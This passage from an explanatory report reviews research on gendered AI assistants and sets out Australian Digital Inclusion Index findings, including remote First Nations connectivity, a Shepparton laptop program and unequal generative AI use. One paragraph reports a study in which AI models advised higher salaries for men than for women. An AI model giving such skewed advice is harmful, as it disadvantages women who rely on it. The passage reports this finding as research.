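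There is much less evidence on how people treat women afterwards. *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) is one of the few direct tests of whether behaviour towards AI carries over to people. American supervisors worked with ChatGPT on a toy company's safety crisis and were told to praise it, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral. Each then wrote an email, without AI, to a subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it.

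So a habit of speech can carry over, at least for a few minutes. But the significant difference was between blame and praise, so praising ChatGPT may have made some people kinder without blame making anyone harsher than usual. The experiment also had nothing to do with gender. Lima and Morisseau, who discuss *The Smart Wife* directly, conclude that little evidence shows people carrying their abuse of assistants into real life. They cite a study in which people who abused robots were also more abusive on Twitter in general, which suggests that some people are nastier to everyone.

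The closest test of whether stereotyped AI strengthens stereotypes used pictures. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, a 2025 paper by Sim, Brigham and colleagues, reports three studies with 1,881 people in total. Some participants saw AI-generated images of people in 12 occupations that matched the usual stereotypes, such as male physicists and female nurses. Others saw images that reversed the stereotypes, and the rest saw only neutral things such as birds and DVDs. They all then sorted words as fast as they could, which tested how much more strongly they linked brilliance with men than with women.

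The stereotyped pictures did not increase this bias. Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief exposure may not be enough to change an already strong bias, which is plausible, since people have seen male physicists all their lives. They also found that frequent users of image generators held more openly sexist views, but this doesn't show which came first. However, earlier research they cite found that people who saw stereotyped image search results favoured men more in hiring decisions.

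The reversed pictures, however, did reduce the bias. Lima and Morisseau describe a similar result, in which a robot that responded to abuse in a feminist way reduced gender bias in boys. The case for the reboot may therefore be stronger than the case that current assistants make people more sexist. If most people already hold the stereotype, a device that contradicts it can change their views more than one that repeats it.

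People may be reluctant to accept such a device. Fewer than 5% of participants in Sim and colleagues' third study preferred the reversed pictures. Lima and Morisseau warn that an assistant that lectures its users about sexism may provoke the attitude it is meant to discourage, and that companies could use such an assistant to look feminist while neglecting the women who work for them.

### Do assistants still sound like women?

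Vijeyarasa writes that voice assistants "almost always default to female". This is out of date for Siri, because Apple stopped giving it a default female voice in 2021. Amazon's guidelines now describe Alexa as having no gender, although the name is still a woman's. Stereotyped voices are still on sale, however. Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (*Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, 2026) played listeners sexualised AI voices from a popular commercial platform. The listeners more often described the female voices as sexualised and submissive, and the male ones as dominant.

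Many people now type to AI, and the book's account fits these conversations less well. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 Americans chat with one of three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. When the researchers told the models to be "neither masculine nor feminine", people rated them as slightly masculine, at 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). This doesn't show how the models come across without that instruction, but earlier studies also found that people tend to think of ChatGPT as male.

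A chatbot that doesn't sound like a wife can still reinforce traditional gender roles through its advice, and changing its voice wouldn't prevent this. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked AI models 86,000 times for advice on negotiating a job offer, changing only details that signalled the candidate's gender. In the larger of their two experiments, all four models recommended higher salaries for men, by between $1,594 and $15,915. They gave higher priority to parental leave and remote work for women, and to company shares and relocation help for men, although the researchers hadn't mentioned anyone's family. The study doesn't show that people follow the advice, and Born and colleagues say long-term research is needed to find out how it affects people's careers.

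## What is Kennedy researching now, and where does AI come into it?

Most of Kennedy's current research concerns people who can't rely on having a good internet connection. AI is a smaller and more recent part of it. In 2024 Kennedy and the rest of the Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII) team expanded their national survey to include questions about generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code.

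### How the ADII turns answers into scores

Researchers at RMIT and Swinburne produce the Australian Digital Inclusion Index every two years in partnership with Telstra. Kennedy is the sixth of ten authors on the latest edition, *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (2025).

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index team posts survey invitations to people's homes and lets them answer online or on paper, so that the survey also reaches people who don't use the internet (*How we collect the data*). In 2024, 3,065 people answered the main survey. The team combined their answers with those of 2,805 First Nations (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander) people from two related projects. Before 2023, the samples were too small to produce a reliable score for First Nations people.

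The researchers score people from 0 to 100 on three dimensions. Access covers how often someone goes online, what devices they have, and the type, speed and data allowance of their connection. In the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, digital ability covers skills ranging from setting a password to judging whether information is trustworthy and running smart home devices. People report their own skills, so the score partly reflects their confidence.

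To measure affordability, the team works out the price of an adequate "bundle" rather than just asking people what they pay. The bundle is unlimited home broadband plus a phone plan with at least 61 GB of data a month for everyone aged 13 or over. The team then subtracts that price from the household's income and converts the remainder into a score.

The age rule makes a large difference to what families pay. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index (2025) estimates that a single parent with two children under 13 needs about A$178 a month for the bundle, or A$292 if both children are teenagers. For families earning less than A$41,600 a year, the bundle then costs 12% of income instead of 7.6%. Kennedy's fellowship was probably about families like these.

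The overall score is the average of the three dimensions. The national score is 73.6, based on 76.8 for access, 70.3 for affordability and 73.6 for digital ability. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *About the Index* sets the threshold for being "included" at 61 and classes anyone on 50 or below as "highly excluded". But an average can hide a serious problem. Someone with 90 for access, 90 for affordability and 20 for digital ability would score about 67 and count as included, despite being able to do very little online.

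### The 2025 results

About one in five Australians (20.6%) scored below 61, including 9.2% who were highly excluded. The proportion below 61 was much higher among people aged 75 and over (66.5%), people in the lowest-income households (63%), those who hadn't finished secondary school (54.5%) and public housing residents (45.2%).

Access scores rose by 4.8 points between the 2023 and 2025 editions, and digital ability scores by 8.7. The team changed how it measures affordability in 2025, so that year's affordability and overall scores can't be compared with earlier ones. The report's conclusion that digital inclusion is improving therefore rests on access and digital ability.

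People aged 75 and over had the largest reported gain in digital ability, with their average rising from 23.3 to 41.5. The researchers think this is probably because more people in this age group went online for the first time and because of digital skills programs. The survey can't show how much each contributed.

Many people with an internet connection still struggle to do what they need with it. For example, 9.7% of Australians have only a mobile service, which usually means less data at a higher price per gigabyte. It is also much harder to fill in a long government form and upload documents on a phone than on a laptop. Others cut back on essentials such as food or bills to pay for the internet. Among one-parent families, 13.4% do this often or always, compared with 5% of Australians overall.

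### Remote First Nations communities

In 2021 Australia's governments set a target of equal digital inclusion for First Nations people by 2026. The 2025 ADII, which uses 2024 data, still found a gap of 10.5 points between First Nations and other Australians.

The gap is much wider in remote communities. RMIT University's *First Nations Australians twice as likely to be digitally excluded* compares people in the remote communities that researchers visited with non-First Nations Australians nationally. The remote communities were 42.4 points behind on access, 19.3 on digital ability and 11 on affordability. The three dimensions count equally, so the overall gap is about 24 points, and access accounts for more than half of it.

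Teaching people digital skills would therefore leave most of the gap in place if they still had no reliable connection at home. In very remote Australia, First Nations people score 19.7 points lower than other residents, so distance is only part of the explanation.

These community figures come from Mapping the Digital Gap, a project ADM+S and Telstra set up in 2021 because there was so little data on remote communities. Daniel Featherstone of RMIT leads it. The ADM+S Centre's *Mapping the Digital Gap* lists Kennedy among the researchers, and Kennedy co-wrote the project's outcomes report with eleven others (Featherstone, Ormond-Parker and colleagues, 2025).

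The researchers made 32 visits to 12 communities from 2022 to 2024. They worked with a First Nations organisation in each place and employed local co-researchers to collect and interpret the data. They looked at every way people get information, including television, radio and talking face to face, and gave each community a report on its results. In RMIT University's *Digital inclusion project puts First Nations voices at the centre*, Kylie Hanslow, the former chief executive of Wujal Wujal's council in Far North Queensland, says the reports were one of the council's main resources when it pushed for faster connections.

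In 2022, 44% of people in the communities used the internet every day and 20% didn't use it at all. By 2024, those figures were 62% and 14%. Among non-First Nations Australians, they were 95% and 2%. The team visited 10 communities in the first year and surveyed 11 in 2024, so some of the change may reflect which places took part. But the 18-point rise in daily use is large, and several communities got a new mobile service or public wi-fi during that time.

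The project published its next results, from nine communities, in November 2026. The Queenslander's *Remote television failures driving up internet costs* (2026) reports that 98% of people said they had internet access, up from 86% two years earlier. The share using Starlink, a satellite internet service, rose from 4% to 24% in one year. These comparisons are also between different sets of communities.

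The same survey suggests that cost is a bigger problem than the 11-point affordability gap implies. Households spent an average of A$345 a month on mobile and internet services, and 83% of respondents said they were giving up or cutting back on essentials to pay for internet access. Bills were high partly because two-thirds of people had no working free-to-air TV and streamed programs using phone data instead. Often a power surge had damaged their satellite equipment and no technician was nearby to fix it.

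The ADII's affordability score can't easily reflect this, because it is based on the price of a standard bundle. Someone who buys a lot of prepaid data because the television is broken may be spending far more than the bundle's price, or getting far less than it includes. As access improves, affordability may become the main obstacle in these communities. Featherstone's team plans to track whether households can keep paying for Starlink.

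The project runs until 2028, and Kennedy is still involved. Kennedy is credited on a 2026 ADM+S report about Galiwin'ku, the largest Yolŋu community in the Northern Territory's East Arnhem region.

### Free laptops and data in Shepparton

Kennedy had a more central role in Connected Students, leading the evaluation of Telstra's Shepparton program, which ran from 2020 to 2022. The ADII can show that poorer households have worse connections, while Connected Students let researchers study what happens when someone else pays for the connection.

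Along with the laptop, each family received a router and a SIM card with two years of unlimited broadband. Families qualified if they had a low income and a child aged 15 to 18 at secondary school. According to Shepparton News' *One-hundred GSSC students to receive free laptops and internet in Australian first*, the plan was to include 100 students. Researchers would contact their families two or three times to ask about study, work, daily routines and internet use. Kennedy's earlier household studies took a similar approach.

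The evaluation found that equipment meant for one student could improve digital inclusion for everyone in the home. This makes sense because a router serves the whole household and a student can show a parent how to use a website. The finding suggests that programs for school students can reach adults who would not sign up for a computer course.

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Related projects* reports that families needed digital skills and quick help when things went wrong, as well as free equipment. Students whose living situation was disrupted needed extra help, and a kit designed for one household may not suit a teenager who moves between several.

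Students in the program could keep the laptop, but the free broadband ended with the project, and their families then faced the same prices as before. One conclusion of the Australian Digital Inclusion Index's report on the trial is that low-income households need good, reliable plans at reasonable prices.

Repeated conversations with families are good for learning how a connection fits into their lives. But they are weaker evidence of how much difference it made, particularly because the program ran during the pandemic, when many families' study and work habits were changing anyway.

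### Other families, rural women and regional infrastructure

Kennedy was also one of the researchers on "Advancing digital inclusion in low-income Australian families", which Michael Dezuanni of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) led from 2021 to 2024. QUT (2023) lists researchers from five universities on the project, along with staff from the charities The Smith Family and yourtown. The ARC funded the project through a scheme for research with outside partners.

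The team interviewed 36 families in six communities, from far north Queensland to Tasmania. According to the interim findings in Education Career's *Poverty study shows tech needs*, many students in low-income families lacked the devices and internet access they needed to finish their schoolwork. Shepparton's problem was therefore not unusual, although 36 families are too few to show how common it is nationally.

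*Improving digital inclusion for women in regional Victoria* (2025), by Kennedy, Livingstone and colleagues, evaluates Rural Women Online, a program of workshops and one-to-one help that the Victorian Women's Trust ran in August and September 2024. The Trust used ADII data to choose the two areas and adapted the sessions to each place. In Shepparton, where 44% of participants spoke a language other than English at home, it provided translators. In Yackandandah, the workshops covered preparing for disasters because local people were worried about them.

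Afterwards, 43% of participants said they felt more capable with digital tools, and 79% said they felt safer online. The second figure is encouraging for older women who avoid the internet because they fear scams, but people can feel safer without getting better at spotting scams. A follow-up some months later would be a better test.

The ADII team is also spending three years evaluating Connecting Victoria, the state government's A$540 million program to improve broadband and mobile coverage at more than 1,400 sites. The researchers are studying whether the signal improves and whether better coverage helps people's work, health and education. The team's description of the evaluation doesn't name individual researchers, so Kennedy's role is unclear.

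### Telstra and government money

Telstra funds Mapping the Digital Gap and co-publishes both that project and the ADII. Two of the ADII's ten authors work for Telstra, and the company's chief executive wrote the foreword. Telstra also sells phone and internet services to many of the people in these studies.

This creates a conflict of interest. The ADII report recommends, for example, that governments help low-income customers pay for home broadband, which could bring Telstra more business. The recommendation is still reasonable, given how many families can't afford a good connection. The conflict is also less worrying because the Social Research Centre at the Australian National University runs the main survey, and the results reflect poorly on the industry. Almost one in five Australians (19.4%) settle for slower speeds or less data to keep the cost down.

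Public money also supports the work. The ARC contributes through ADM+S, and in 2024 the federal government gave the ADII team A$6 million to survey more First Nations people in cities and regional areas. The ADM+S Centre's *Measuring Digital Inclusion for First Nations Australians* project does those surveys, but Kennedy isn't listed on its team. Governments have an interest in the results because the national figures are used to judge progress towards their own target.

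### Who uses generative AI

In 2024, more than 5,500 adults answered the survey's new AI questions, and 45.6% had recently used a generative AI tool. Kennedy was the third of five authors on the article that presented these findings, Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues' *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (2025). In the article, "AI divide" means that some groups use AI much more than others and may benefit more from it.

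| Group | Recently used generative AI |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 69.1% |
| Aged 65–74 | 15.5% |
| Students | 78.9% |
| Bachelor's degree | 62.2% |
| Did not complete high school | 20.6% |
| Professionals | 67.9% |
| Managers | 52.2% |
| Labourers | 31.8% |
| Machinery operators | 26.7% |
| Speak a language other than English at home | 58.1% |
| Speak only English at home | 40.5% |

Most of these differences resemble earlier gaps in internet use, and they overlap. Older Australians are less likely to have finished school, for instance, so the low figure for people without a high school education may be partly due to age. Comparing one characteristic at a time can't separate the effects of age and education.

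Language is the main exception to the usual pattern. Hegarty and colleagues suggest that people who speak another language at home may use AI more because its translation has improved. That is plausible, but this group may also include more students and young people, who use AI heavily whatever language they speak.

The other surprising result is that, among people who used AI, 19% of those in remote areas had talked to a chatbot for conversation or social connection, compared with 7.7% in cities. The survey didn't establish why, so the result doesn't show that remote Australians are turning to chatbots because they're lonely. The 19% also covers only AI users in remote areas, who may be a fairly small and unusual group.

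The survey has the advantage of including people who are rarely or never online. This should make its estimate of AI use lower than an online survey's, but its figure of 45.6% was higher than the 39% found in another Australian study from 2024. The wording of the questions or the timing may explain the difference. The 45.6% figure could also be too low if people used AI inside a search engine without thinking of it as a generative AI tool.

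The ADII's 2024 figures are now old for such a fast-moving technology, so they are best treated as a starting point for measuring later change. auDA, which manages Australia's .au web addresses, published the *Digital Lives of Australians 2025 report* (2025), based on a slightly later survey of 2,000 consumers in February and March 2025. It says AI use has "reached widespread adoption". But the survey was online, so it is a poor guide to the people most likely to be left out.

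### Risks and remedies

Hegarty and colleagues worry that people with weaker digital skills will get less out of AI and be more exposed to its harms, such as deepfakes and convincing scams. The two problems can reinforce each other. Someone who nearly falls for a fake phone call may avoid new technology, get less practice with it and find it harder to use services that depend on it. The researchers also mention people relying too much on AI for important decisions, and the harms of persuasive AI companions.

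The survey recorded who had used AI recently but not who had benefited, so it supports the first half of this argument better than the second. A student who uses a chatbot to avoid learning something may be worse off than a labourer who has never used one. To show that unequal use leads to unequal benefits, researchers would need to track people's work, studies and finances over time.

The cost of AI tools could also widen the divide. Hegarty and colleagues found that 13.6% of users paid for a premium AI tool. The ADII report gives almost the same figure, 13.7%, but as a share of all Australians, which would make the share of users who paid about twice what Hegarty and colleagues found. Either way, a subscription adds another monthly bill for families who already struggle to afford broadband.

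Hegarty and colleagues mainly propose teaching AI skills to everyone, including people who don't need them for a job. The ADII report also recommends that governments set targets for the skills people need to use generative AI safely. It recommends extending the kind of local, face-to-face help that Australia already offers people over 50, with support in first languages, and keeping phone and in-person services open for those who can't manage online.
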